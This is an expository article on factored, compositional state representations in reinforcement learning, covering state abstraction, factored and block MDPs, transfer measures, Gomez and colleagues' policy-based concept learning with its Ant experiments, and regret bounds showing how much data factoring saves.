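# Compositional state representations in reinforcement learning: several learned factors instead of one partition

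## States, partitions and factored states

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts repeatedly in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. To reuse what it learns, the agent has to treat some situations as alike. It can sort them into mutually exclusive categories, or it can describe each situation by several separate variables, such as what object is near and where it lies, and learn to identify each variable on its own. Researchers call the second kind of description compositional. The hope is that an agent that has learned "wall" and "on the left" in one task can use both in another, perhaps in combinations it has not encountered. Whether this works depends on how much the separate variables help in later tasks and whether agents reliably learn the right variables.

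### Agents, policies and tasks

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function. The state contains everything about the agent's situation that matters for what happens next. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, writes this condition as an equation in which the earlier history changes no prediction once the current state and action are known. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples of states, with a motor command and a treatment as the corresponding actions.

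A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. If the episode has no natural end, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Many algorithms use an action-value function q(s, a), the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy from then on. With few states, the agent can store q as a table and fill in each row by visiting that state. If every camera image is a separate state, the agent visits almost no state twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and training determines which states the network treats as alike.

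*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) models each task as an MDP, so changing the reward rule or the dynamics creates a new task. When an agent faces many tasks with the same body, it helps to keep the states and actions fixed and let the rest vary. *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomez, Quijano and Giraldo, 2020) writes the reward as r(s, a, c), where c is the task, also called the context. A legged robot might gain reward for touching a green sphere under one value of c and lose reward for the same touch under another.

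### One label per state

Abel defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each state to an abstract state. The dissertation's example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. If the floor is a grid 5 squares wide and 20 long, there are 100 states, but the agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best action. So φ can keep only the distance along the hall, which leaves 20 abstract states.

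Merging states can lose information needed to predict what an action will do. If a pillar stands in one column of the hallway, the label "row 7" no longer determines whether a step forward will succeed, because that now depends on the column, which φ discards. Abel builds an MDP over the labels by taking a weighted average over the underlying states. This MDP may be wrong in detail and still support good policies. The value loss is the gap in expected return between the best policy on full states and the best policy that depends only on the labels.

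The maximum loss depends on the rule for merging states. If φ merges two states only when every action has the same optimal value in both, the loss is zero. If the values may differ by up to ε, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to ε. A looser rule merges two states whenever the same action is best in both. This also causes no loss on the current task, but it transfers poorly to tasks with a different reward, because states that share a best action under one reward may not share one under another.

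φ gives each state exactly one label. The states that share a label form a cell, and the cells cover every state without overlapping, so together they form a partition. An abstraction that draws every label from one list is a single partition. When φ is not given in advance, the agent has to learn it as a classifier, typically a neural network.

### Several factors per state

An agent might attend to one spot at a time. The spot lies ahead, to the left, to the right or behind, and it holds a wall, a target or nothing. Many different camera images fall under "wall, left". This example simplifies what Gomez and colleagues found when they trained two classifiers instead of one on the experience of a simulated four-legged robot.

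A single partition needs 3 × 4 = 12 labels to keep all these situations apart. "Wall left" is one of them and "wall right" is another, with no more connection between them than between any other two entries. A factored state describes the same situation as a pair, (kind, position). Each member of the pair is a factor, and each factor has its own classifier, one with 3 classes and one with 4, which makes 7 in all. The numbers move apart as the world gets richer:

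| The agent's world | Labels in one list | Classes across separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kinds, 4 positions | 12 | 7 |
| A fourth kind, say a door | 16 | 8 |
| 3 kinds, a fifth position | 15 | 8 |
| 3 kinds, 4 positions, and whether the agent carries a load | 24 | 9 |

If a single partition gives each combination of factor values its own label, the number of labels is the product of the numbers of values each factor can take. With a separate classifier for each factor, the total number of classes is only the sum of those numbers. For ten yes-or-no factors, the partition has 1,024 labels and the classifiers have 20 classes in total.

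Factored states cannot express more than a single partition can. A pair of classifiers is a function from states to labels, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), φ₂(s)), whose labels are pairs, so it too divides the state space into cells. Each cell is an intersection, such as the states that are both "wall" and "left". The 12 intersections match the 12 entries of the list one for one.

The two representations differ in what the agent can learn separately and reuse. Suppose it has 1,200 labelled images, spread evenly across the labels. The single classifier has 100 examples for each label. The kind classifier has 400 for each kind, because walls count as walls in every position, and the position classifier has 300 for each position. If the agent then encounters doors, the single classifier needs four new labels, each with its own examples. The kind classifier needs one new class, and the position classifier can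 stay as it is, provided that a door on the left looks enough like a wall on the left for the classifier to place it.

The saving is limited to the classifiers unless the policy has the right form. A policy stored as a table over pairs still has 12 rows for each task, as many as before, unless the task ignores a factor. For example, an agent that only has to turn and face the spot, whatever is there, needs 4 rows. A single list of labels is sometimes more economical. If the direction of an empty spot mattered to no task, 9 labels would be enough (four for walls, four for targets and one for "nothing"), while the pair of classifiers would still distinguish 12 cells.

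The pair format also doesn't guarantee meaningful factors. There are 12! ways, about 479 million, to match the 12 situations with the 12 pairs of class numbers, and all of them keep the situations distinct. In only 3! × 4! = 144 of them does one classifier track kind and the other position, up to a renaming of the classes. In the rest, at least one classifier mixes kind and position, which makes it useless for recognising a wall somewhere new. The agent therefore needs something beyond the ability to tell the situations apart to learn one of the 144.

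### Factored MDPs and block MDPs

The two kinds of description each have a formal model. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a long survey of planning with MDPs, calls a state space flat if it has one state variable and factored if it has more than one. A factored MDP adds an assumption about how one moment leads to the next. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, trace the idea to work by Boutilier and colleagues in 1995. The state is a tuple x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each factor has parents, the factors whose present values affect its next value, and the probability of the whole next state is a product with one term per factor:

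P(x′ | x) = P(x₁′ | u₁) × P(x₂′ | u₂) × … × P(xₙ′ | uₙ)

Here uᵢ denotes the current values of factor i's parents. Each action has its own version of the formula. The reward also splits into a sum of terms that each depend on a few factors.

When the agent in the example with walls and targets makes a quarter turn to the left while attending to the same spot, a wall that was ahead is now to its right but is still a wall. The next kind therefore has only the current kind as a parent, and the next position has only the current position. For this action, a transition table over the 12 labels has 12 × 12 = 144 entries, while separate tables for kind and position have 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 in total.

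A factor's parents can also include other factors. Guestrin and colleagues describe four computers in a ring, each either working or failed, where a failure makes the next machine more likely to fail. The parents of a machine's next status are its own present status and that of the machine before it. A working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if the machine before it works and 0.475 if that machine has failed. A failed machine recovers with probability 0.0475 if the machine before it works. If one machine has failed and none is rebooted, the chance that all four work at the next step is 0.0475 × 0.475 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 2 per cent.

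*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) has an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Its state has six factors. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab take five values each, and the other four factors are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot has coffee. That makes 400 states and, for a robot that just keeps moving round its circuit, a transition table of 160,000 entries. The factored model needs 66 entries: 25 for location, 25 for tidiness and 4 for each of the others. This is the best case, since no factor affects any other. Once the robot also delivers the coffee, some factors have extra parents and the count rises. If a robot that spills its coffee may drop its mail in the same accident, the simple product is no longer correct, because the new values of the two factors depend on each other. The term for mail then has to take the new value of coffee as a further parent.

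The size of the description grows polynomially with the number of factors as long as each factor has few parents, while the number of states grows exponentially. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) makes this point about its own formal version. A short description need not make the problem easy to solve. Guestrin and colleagues note that exact methods typically work with a value for every state and so can still be intractable. They use approximations instead, which they tried on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) notes that factored MDPs do not naturally lead to factored policies either. In the wall-and-target example, kind and position may change quite independently, but the agent's right response to something on the left still depends on whether it is a wall or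 a target.

The block MDP formalizes the single partition. The environment moves among a finite set of hidden states, and at each step the agent receives only an observation, such as an image. The defining assumption is that each observation can come from only one hidden state. The observations therefore fall into disjoint blocks, one per hidden state, and a perfect decoding function from observations to hidden states exists, though the agent does not have it. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name, though earlier work had already relied on the same assumption. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) identifies this assumption as the key difference from general partially observable problems, where the same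 image may come from two different states and the agent may need memory to tell them apart.

Du and colleagues admit that the assumption looks severe, but argue that efficient learning requires it if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the hidden state. The assumption lets them aim for algorithms whose data requirements depend on the number of hidden states and not explicitly on the number of possible images, which may be infinite. Finding the decoder is still the hard part. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), this is a fairly direct supervised learning problem if the hidden states are available during training, as they can be in a simulator, and is strictly harder without them.

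The hidden states of a block MDP are labels with no internal structure. Hidden states 5 and 6 may both involve a wall, but the definition has no way to express this. A block MDP can be combined with a factored MDP by making the hidden state a tuple of factors, all of which can be read from the image. This combination is the natural formal setting for an agent with a camera and one classifier per factor.

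### Measuring transfer

A factored state has to prove useful in later tasks. The core idea of transfer, according to *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), is that experience gained in one task can improve learning in a related but different one. Researchers usually measure this by comparing two learning curves on the new task, one for an agent that uses something learned in earlier tasks and one for an agent that starts from scratch. Jumpstart is the gap between the curves at the start. Final (or asymptotic) performance compares them after both have levelled off. Time to threshold compares how long each agent takes to reach a chosen return. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey of methods up to current robot models, still recommends these measures.

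Jumpstart, time to threshold and final performance need not agree. Suppose an agent learning from scratch starts at a return of 0, reaches 80 after 100 episodes and levels off at 100. A second agent, given a learned state description, also starts at 0 but reaches 80 after 25 episodes and levels off at 90. The state description gives no jumpstart, cuts the time to threshold to a quarter, and lowers final performance by 10. This pattern is reasonable to expect when only a state description is transferred, because its labels don't specify what to do and a coarse description may drop details that the best policy needs.

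The choice of threshold also matters, since the second agent never reaches 95. According to *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), time to threshold can measure either mastery of the new task or the ability to generalise, depending on the threshold.

Narvekar and colleagues distinguish weak transfer, which ignores the time spent on earlier tasks, from strong transfer, which counts it. If the second agent needed 300 episodes of earlier training to learn its state description, it has used 325 episodes in total to reach 80, while the other agent has used 100. The description saves 75 episodes per new task, so it makes up for the earlier training after four new tasks.

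Zero-shot transfer is the strictest test, because the agent gets no practice on the new task. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* treats success there as jumpstart with an adaptation budget of zero. For factored states, the most informative zero-shot test uses a combination of factor values that was withheld from training. For example, an agent may have met walls on all four sides, and targets everywhere except behind it, so it has seen targets and has seen things behind it, but never a target behind it. Correct behaviour on such a combination is called combinatorial generalisation. A single list of states can't support this, since its label for "target behind" has no training examples. A pair of classifiers can at least produce the right pair of labels, if the position classifier has learned to recognise "behind" for things in general and not only for walls and empty floor.

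## One classifier per factor, trained on the agent's own policies

An agent that turns away from walls and walks straight across open ground already distinguishes the two in its behaviour, even if nobody has labelled its camera images. Gomez and colleagues use such behaviour to learn concepts. Their agent first learns policies for several tasks, then trains a classifier to group the states that those policies treat alike. These groups become its concepts.

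Their preprint appeared in 2020 and was last revised in February 2022. Gomez's publication list gives the title of the journal version, also from 2022, as *Information Optimization and Transferable State Abstractions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Nearly all of the work concerns one classifier, and so a single partition. The three researchers devote one paragraph to the proposal to use one classifier per factor, and that paragraph was already in the manuscript they sent to the journal in February 2021.

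That paragraph appears to be the first explicit statement of the idea as a learning method. Factored MDPs are some 25 years older, but a human designer usually writes down their factors. *Concept-Aware Feature Extraction for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Winder and desJardins, is closely related. Its agents form concepts from their observations, attach actions to them and can learn the concepts in parallel. So Gomez and colleagues should be credited only with being the first to split one learned label into several, give each its own classifier, and train all the classifiers on a single objective.

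Gomez and colleagues share only the classifier across tasks and let the agent learn a new policy for each one. This is a compromise between two common designs. An agent that trains a separate network for each task has nothing to carry over to the next one. If it instead trains one network for all tasks, with the task as an extra input, the tasks tend to interfere with each other.

### Concepts as intersections of policies

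Once an agent knows the best action for every state of a task, its policy sorts the states into groups, one per action. Gomez and colleagues use ball games to explain how these groups help. A tennis player hits the ball whenever it is in front of her. Suppose she takes up basketball and once finds that she should catch a ball in front of her. She then has reason to catch the next one too, because her tennis policy already puts the two situations in the same group. If this turns out to be right, she can be even more confident that the two situations will share an action in a third game, though the action itself may be different.

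A concept, in this sense, is a set of states for which the choice of action depends on the task and not on which state of the set the agent is in. To find the concepts, one overlays the groups from all the tasks and takes their intersections. Here is a small example, with a robot that can walk on, turn left or turn right. In one task it gains reward for reaching targets, and in the other it gains reward for staying away from them. Sensible policies might look like this:

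| What the robot faces | Action when gathering targets | Action when avoiding targets |
|---|---|---|
| Target ahead | walk on | turn left |
| Target on the left | turn left | turn right |
| Target on the right | turn right | turn left |
| Wall ahead | turn left | turn left |
| Wall on the left | walk on | walk on |
| Wall on the right | walk on | walk on |
| Nothing | walk on | walk on |

By itself, the gathering policy groups "target ahead" with "nothing", because the robot keeps walking in both cases. The avoiding policy separates these two but groups "target ahead" with "wall ahead". Two situations share a concept only if the robot acts the same way in both under each policy, which gives five concepts. The first four rows are separate concepts, and the last three rows share the fifth.

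With 3 actions and 2 tasks, there could have been 9 concepts, one for each pair of actions. The main experiment of Gomez and colleagues has 3 actions and 4 tasks, so the policies could divide the state space into up to 3⁴ = 81 cells. The real number is usually much smaller because many combinations of actions never occur.

The last three rows of the table share a concept because the robot has no reason to tell them apart in either task. A third task that rewarded it for following a wall on its left would separate them. The concepts the agent can learn to recognise therefore depend on the tasks it has practised.

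Each of these concepts corresponds to a tuple with one entry per task, such as (walk on, turn left). This is technically already a factored state, but its factors are "what to do when gathering" and "what to do when avoiding". Reusing "wall" and "left" would require different factors.

### The training objective

Real policies come from neural networks. They are partly random and never agree perfectly across a group of states, so the classifier needs a criterion that allows for degrees. Write s for the state, a for the action, c for the task and z for the concept that the classifier assigns. Gomez and colleagues choose the classifier that minimises the conditional mutual information

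I(s; a | z, c)

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The conditional form used here measures how much learning the full state further reduces uncertainty about the agent's action once the concept and the task are known. If it is zero, the concept contains everything about the state that matters for choosing an action in those tasks.

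In the robot example, suppose that all seven situations are equally common in both tasks. With the five concepts above, the objective is zero. If we merge "target on the left" and "target on the right" into one concept, "target at the side", the robot is equally likely to need a left turn or a right turn when it meets this concept. In both tasks, seeing the full state would then give one bit of information about which turn it needs. The robot meets this concept two times in seven, so the objective rises to 2/7, or about 0.29 bits.

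An equivalent way to state the goal is to maximise I(a; z | c), the information that the concept gives about the action. If the action depends on the concept only through the state, the chain rule of information theory gives

I(a; z | c) + I(s; a | z, c) = I(s; a | c)

The agent's policies fix the right-hand side before the classifier starts training, so raising one term on the left lowers the other. In the example, the total is 1.41 bits. The five concepts capture all of it, and the version with the merged side targets captures 1.13 bits.

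A classifier that gives every state its own label also scores zero on this objective, but it groups nothing. Gomez and colleagues therefore add a penalty on I(z; s | c), the amount of detail that the concept keeps about the state. The result is an information bottleneck, an established method for compressing one variable while preserving its information about another. In the example, seven separate labels keep 2.81 bits of detail and five keep 2.13. Both sets carry the same information about the action, so five labels incur a smaller penalty. Merging the two side targets would remove a further 0.29 bits of detail but also lose 0.29 bits about the action. With a penalty weight of about 0.1, the merge would make the overall objective worse.

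*State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* (2019) had already used the information bottleneck to balance compression against performance when a learner imitates a demonstrator. Gomez and colleagues replace the demonstrator with several of the agent's own earlier policies. They note that their algorithm could be seen as a way of learning from someone else's optimal behaviour.

The training procedure estimates these quantities by counting. For each batch of stored experience, the classifier assigns concept probabilities to the states and the learned policies supply action probabilities. The algorithm uses both to update a running table with one entry for each combination of task, concept and action, reducing older counts by 1 per cent per batch. Dividing the entries by their row totals gives the average policy for each concept, which the algorithm uses to compute the information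 terms and adjust the classifier. The loss also includes a reward, with weight 0.1, for concepts that help predict the next concept after an action. In the robot example, neither policy separates a wall on the left from a wall on the right, but this term could, because a left turn puts only the left wall in front of the robot.

### A bound on what the concepts lose

The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best policy's. Gomez and colleagues prove two results about it, for states, tasks and concepts that take discrete values. The first limits the regret of any policy π′ by its average distance from the best policy π*:

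regret² ≤ C × E[KL(π* ‖ π′)]

C is a constant, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The average is over tasks, states and concepts.

The second result concerns policies that see only the concept and the task. Such a policy has to use the same action probabilities in every state of a concept. The probabilities that lie closest to the best policy, in average KL distance, are simply the best policy's own probabilities averaged over the concept's states. The average distance that remains is exactly the mutual information from the training objective, so for this averaged policy

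regret² ≤ C × I(s; a | z, c)

The example with side targets confirms the match. When a target is on the left or right, the averaged gathering policy turns either way with equal probability, so it is one bit away from the correct policy. These two situations make up two sevenths of the total, so the average distance is 0.29 bits, as before. Because the regret is squared, the classifier has to cut the information to a quarter to halve the guaranteed maximum regret.

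The averaged policy has the lowest bound, but not always the lowest regret. If targets on the left were worth far more than those on the right, a robot that could not tell them apart would do better to turn left every time than to choose a side at random. The theorem also refers to the best policies, whereas the classifier learns from whatever policies the agent has acquired, including their mistakes.

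The guarantee also holds for a task the agent has not practised, provided that it uses the information between states and that task's own best actions. The loss on a new task is therefore small if the best action hardly varies within each concept. If the training tasks are a fair sample of future tasks, a low average loss in training suggests a low average loss later. Otherwise, results on the training tasks don't guarantee a small loss on new ones. The robot's five concepts would be of little use for following a wall on the left, since one of them covers left walls, right walls and open ground.

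Abstractions that merge states that share a best action in a single task transfer poorly. Requiring agreement across several tasks reduces the problem to the extent that the tasks are varied. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that useful concepts exist only if the tasks of interest form a very particular subset of all possible tasks, in which large clusters of states call for similar behaviour. They compare this assumption with the expectations about objects and colours that humans seem to be born with.

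### Using concepts to learn a new policy

In a new task, the classifier distinguishes between states but does not determine which actions to take in them. The agent learns this with two policies at once. One is a table of the estimated return of each action for every concept, and the other is a neural network that takes the full state as input.

Gomez and colleagues fill the table by a Monte Carlo method, which estimates an action's value from the rewards that follow it. They avoid the more common Q-learning, which updates one estimate from the next, because a concept describes the state only partially. Two situations with the same concept may lead to quite different futures, and Q-learning would spread the resulting errors from one estimate to others. After each episode, the table shifts towards the actions with higher estimated returns, and a limit on the size of the shift keeps a single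 unusual episode from changing it drastically.

The network learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards an agent for both high returns and varied behaviour. An added loss term pulls the network's average probabilities over all states of a concept towards the table's probabilities for that concept, so individual states can still deviate. The concepts can therefore guide the network early in training, while it can still learn distinctions that they miss. Gomez and colleagues call this guidance a concept prior.

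### Several classifiers in place of one

Up to this point every state has had exactly one concept. Gomez and colleagues object to this restriction in their section on simple and composite concepts. If an agent can perceive only one concept at a time, each concept has to describe the whole situation, and such complicated concepts may not carry over to new tasks. Their remedy is to replace z by a tuple

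z = (z₁, z₂, …, zₙ)

in which every part has its own classifier. Each classifier learns a family of simple concepts, and a combination of simple concepts makes a composite one. The objective stays the same, with the whole tuple in the place of z.

For a simulated walking robot, the classes that their single classifier learned include "wall in front, far", "wall in front, close" and "in front of or inside a target". It treats these as three unrelated classes, whereas a position classifier would give them a shared label.

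The objective has no term that rewards the classifiers for tracking different things, and a proof below shows that a pair mixing kind and position scores just as highly as a pair that separates them. Gomez and colleagues say that they impose no constraint or explicit bias towards separate factors. They suggest that the separation comes from the tasks, because physical rules determine the best behaviour in them and sensible behaviour depends on simple properties of objects.

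Gomez and colleagues describe the policy over concepts as tabular, so it still has a row for every combination after the split, which limits how much data the split can save. With 3 kinds, 4 positions, 4 tasks and 3 actions, the count table in the training procedure would have 144 entries, the same number as for a single classifier with 12 labels.

### The experiments with one classifier

Gomez and colleagues first tested their method on two simulated bodies. The Hopper has a single leg with three motors and moves in a vertical plane. All its tasks reward movement to the right but differ in whether the body should stay high or low, or move fast or slowly. They relaxed the rules that normally end an episode, so that the Hopper could also crouch, and switched tasks at random during episodes. The concepts that emerged describe the Hopper's body, such as a bent or extended leg, and its motion,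 such as jumping, landing or falling.

The Ant has four legs with eight joints, and it receives both joint measurements and a camera image. Its training had three stages. In the first, the Ant learned three skills (walking in a given direction, turning left and turning right), which then served as its actions. In the second, it learned a separate policy for each of four tasks, all of which reward speed. The only objects in these tasks are walls and green spherical targets. Two tasks have no targets, one rewards the Ant for entering targets, and one penalises it for doing so. The researchers stored the Ant's experience, trained the classifier on it, and then had the Ant relearn the same four tasks from scratch with concept priors. In the third stage, the Ant had to find the exit of a cross-shaped maze it had not seen before.

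In the 2022 revision, the Ant with concept priors reaches half of the best return of the baseline, plain SAC, 5.8 to 7.5 times sooner in the four known tasks. It reaches the 80 per cent mark later than the baseline in one task, and its final performance is usually lower. The 2021 manuscript gives episode counts for an earlier version of the comparison, in which the speed-up at the halfway mark was larger, at about 7 to 10 times:

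| Task | Episodes to 50% of the maximum return, SAC alone | The same, with concept priors | Episodes to 85%, SAC alone | The same, with concept priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with walls | 87 | 9 | 124 | 26 |
| Square track | 92 | 9 | 129 | 24 |
| Gather targets | 255 | 36 | 362 | not reached |
| Avoid targets | 138 | 16 | 182 | 45 |
| Cross-shaped maze (new) | 20 | 10 | 35 | 15 |

Each learning curve for the known tasks averages four runs. Final returns were 0 to 30 per cent lower with concept priors than without them. Gomez and colleagues attribute the loss to how the Ant explored. It chose all its actions from the concept table while learning, so it seldom tried anything the table could not represent. They expected that exploring with both policies would remove the loss.

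With this exploration policy, the fast learning curves might reflect only the table, with the neural network learning no faster than before. To check this, the researchers stopped after 50 episodes and let the network act alone. It did significantly better with concept priors than without them in every known task (p < 0.02).

A speed-up on known tasks is weak evidence of transfer, because the classifier learned from policies that already solved those tasks. It might have memorised a separate set of labels for each one. To check, Gomez and colleagues measured how much knowing the task reduces uncertainty about the concept. The entropy of the concepts, which measures the uncertainty about which one the Ant will meet, was 2.44, and the mutual information between concept and task was 0.19. The tasks therefore do share concepts, since knowing the task removes only about 8 per cent of the uncertainty,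 whereas separate sets of labels would have removed nearly all of it. Still, a partition made from these four policies should suit these four tasks, however it performs on others.

The maze is the better test, and the gain there is smaller. The Ant learned about twice as fast with concept priors, and the difference in average return was statistically significant over the first 70,000 training steps. The agents with and without concept priors both used an additional method that encourages exploration of unfamiliar states, because the only reward is at the exit. The maze has a new layout and goal but familiar objects, with walls like those in the earlier tasks and a green sphere marking the exit. The experiment didn't hold back any combination of object and position from training, so it cannot show combinatorial generalisation.

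Whether concepts reduce training overall depends on whether the earlier tasks are counted. The Ant reached the 85 per cent mark in the maze 20 episodes sooner with concepts, but it had needed 797 episodes without them to reach the same mark in the four earlier tasks together. If the episodes are of similar length, it would take about 40 such mazes to make up for that training. An agent that had to learn the four tasks anyway only has to train the classifier, which uses stored experience and no new episodes.

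The 2022 revision adds tests on Lunar Lander, a standard simulated problem in which a small craft has to land safely. These tests gave mixed results.

In a comparison that bears directly on the theory, Gomez and colleagues' 2021 manuscript describes a second classifier trained on I(s; a | z), which leaves out the task. This criterion assumes that the agent should always behave the same way in some states. It can fail for the small robot from the earlier example. When a target is on its left, the robot turns left in one task and right in the other. When a target is on its right, it does the reverse. Averaged over the two tasks, its behaviour is identical in both situations, so a criterion that ignores the task merges them without penalty.

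The Ant also did worse with the objective that ignores the task. Its final return in the gathering task was 1,084 with that objective and 3,390 with the full one. In the avoiding task, the returns were 128 and 493. The gap was small in the two tasks without targets, 619 against 724 and 574 against 599, and the second gap is well within the variation between runs. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the classifier without task information never learned the concept of a target, because the Ant had to do opposite things with targets in different tasks. This is their strongest evidence about how concepts form. It supports conditioning on the task, but it doesn't show whether to use one classifier or several.

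### The evidence for several classifiers

For the factored version, the main text describes one figure from the supplement. Gomez and colleagues trained two classifiers on the Ant's experience and looked at what each had learned. The first usually distinguished walls, targets and empty space. The second tracked the object's position relative to the Ant and seemed to fail more often. The main text gives neither the classifiers' error rates nor the number of training runs that produced this division.

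For the Ant, the researchers specified only how many classes each classifier should have. This is still a substantial hint, because someone who knows that there are three kinds of thing and a handful of positions can choose numbers to match, and a classifier with only three classes can't represent every position separately. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would have no such guidance, and the main text doesn't cover what happens when the numbers are wrong.

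The main text also reports no learning curve, return or speed-up for an Ant with two classifiers. All the gains in the table above come from a single partition. To measure what the factors add, one would have to train an Ant with one classifier and an Ant with two on the maze, giving both the same number of distinguishable situations. A sharper version would withhold one combination from the stored experience, such as targets on the left, and test whether the pair of classifiers recognises it. Gomez and colleagues describe neither experiment.

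They read the figure as a sign that their objective encourages simple, separate concepts that an agent can combine. But the objective does not favor this division over others, so something else may have produced it, perhaps the number of classes, the network's architecture or the visual differences between walls and targets. They also leave open whether the method could find concepts more abstract than walls and positions, and think this would probably require further built-in assumptions, for instance about modularity or causal relations.

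Later work does not seem to have developed the proposal further. Gomez's next article on the publication list, *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (2024), written with Michael Bowling and Marlos Machado, gives states continuous coordinates based on how the environment's transitions connect them. It does not use the agent's policies to define concepts.

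## Proofs about how much data a factored state saves

Gomez and colleagues did not compare an Ant with two classifiers to an Ant with one. Theorists have made a similar comparison mathematically, for agents that can already read every factor of their state correctly. They work out how much experience such an agent needs to act nearly as well as the best policy, and how much more an agent with a single list of states needs.

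### Counting what the agent has to learn

If a world has 10 yes-or-no factors and 5 actions, and the next value of each factor depends on the action and 2 parent factors, the agent needs a table with 4 × 5 = 20 rows to predict one factor, one row for each combination of parent values and action. Each row holds one number, the probability that the next value is "yes", so the ten factors together require 200 numbers.

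If the agent treats the same world as one list of states, the list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The transition table then has a row for each of the 1,024 × 5 = 5,120 state-action pairs. Each row gives the probabilities of 1,024 possible next states, and since these sum to 1, the agent has to estimate 1,023 of them. That makes 5,237,760 numbers in total.

Factoring also lets the agent learn more from each step, because every step adds an observation to all ten small tables. If the agent's steps fall evenly across the rows, 2,000 steps give each row of the small tables 100 observations but leave about two thirds of the rows in the large table empty.

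The saving in data is smaller than the ratio of 200 to 5,237,760 suggests. To predict a whole state, the agent multiplies ten estimates and their errors add up, so each factor must be estimated ten times as accurately to keep the total error within the same limit. The error of an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so this takes 100 times as many observations per row. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that grows in this way, with the square of the number of factors. Leaving out constants and a shared multiplier, the bound in the example is 4,000 steps, against 5.2 million for the single list, a saving of about 1,300 times. With 30 factors the bound rises only to 36,000 steps, while the number of state–action pairs reaches 5.4 billion, so a model that meets the guarantee must predict correctly in states that the agent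 has never visited.

This argument assumes that the agent can recognise the factors of an unfamiliar state. *Learning with Hidden Factorial Structure* (Arnal, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains why that matters for neural networks. A network that learns an unrelated code for every input can predict nothing about an input missing from its training data, however neatly the world divides into factors. If the code for each input is instead a sum of codes for its factors, the network can combine what it learned about each factor from other inputs.

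### Guarantees when the dependencies are known

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) turned this kind of counting into a guarantee for an agent that learns as it acts. It adapted an earlier algorithm for unfactored MDPs so that the running time grows polynomially with the number of parameters in the factored model. The agent knows from the start which factors are the parents of which, but not the probabilities, and it can call on a separate planning algorithm that finds a good policy for any model it has learned.

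A polynomial bound can still be very large, and the early ones contained several high-order terms. Later work therefore concentrated on regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, proved the first near-optimal regret bounds for factored MDPs, using two algorithms. UCRL-Factored keeps a range of plausible probabilities for each row and acts as if the most favourable ones were true. PSRL draws a model at random, in proportion to how well each model fits the data, and follows that model's best policy.

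To measure how much factoring reduces regret, we need to know the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee with a single list of states. This grows with the square root of the product of the number of state–action pairs and the number of episodes. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) proves that an agent can attain this rate even if an adversary chooses the losses in every episode. In the example, regret depends on the 5,120 state–action pairs rather than the 5.2 million transition probabilities, because an agent can act well without knowing every probability precisely. According to Steier, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy also grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs.

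For factored MDPs, Rosenberg and Mansour, in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*, proved a lower limit. Up to logarithms, worst-case regret must grow at least with the square root of

number of factors × combinations of parent values × actions × steps

An algorithm by Chen and colleagues attains this rate, although its running time is exponential. In the example, the product of the first three terms is 10 × 4 × 5 = 200, the number of rows in the small tables. The next table compares the two rates as the number of factors grows, leaving out logarithms and terms that depend on the task's length. The last column is the square root of the ratio of the two columns before it.

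| Yes-or-no factors | State–action pairs in one list | Rows across the factors' tables | How many times lower the regret is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,120 | 200 | 5 |
| 20 | 5,242,880 | 400 | 114 |
| 30 | 5,368,709,120 | 600 | 3,000 |

With ten factors, factoring the state reduces the data needed only about fivefold. The gain grows exponentially with the number of factors if each factor still has two parents. Each extra parent doubles the size of a binary factor's table, so the gain shrinks as factors depend on more of the others.

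Factoring also saves nothing within a factor that has many values. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) studies states that divide into a part the agent controls and a part it can't influence. In the hardest case, the agent faces one of N situations at random and bets on which of two outcomes will follow. The probabilities differ between situations, so the agent has to learn them separately for each one. Its regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the product of the number of uncontrollable states and the number of episodes.

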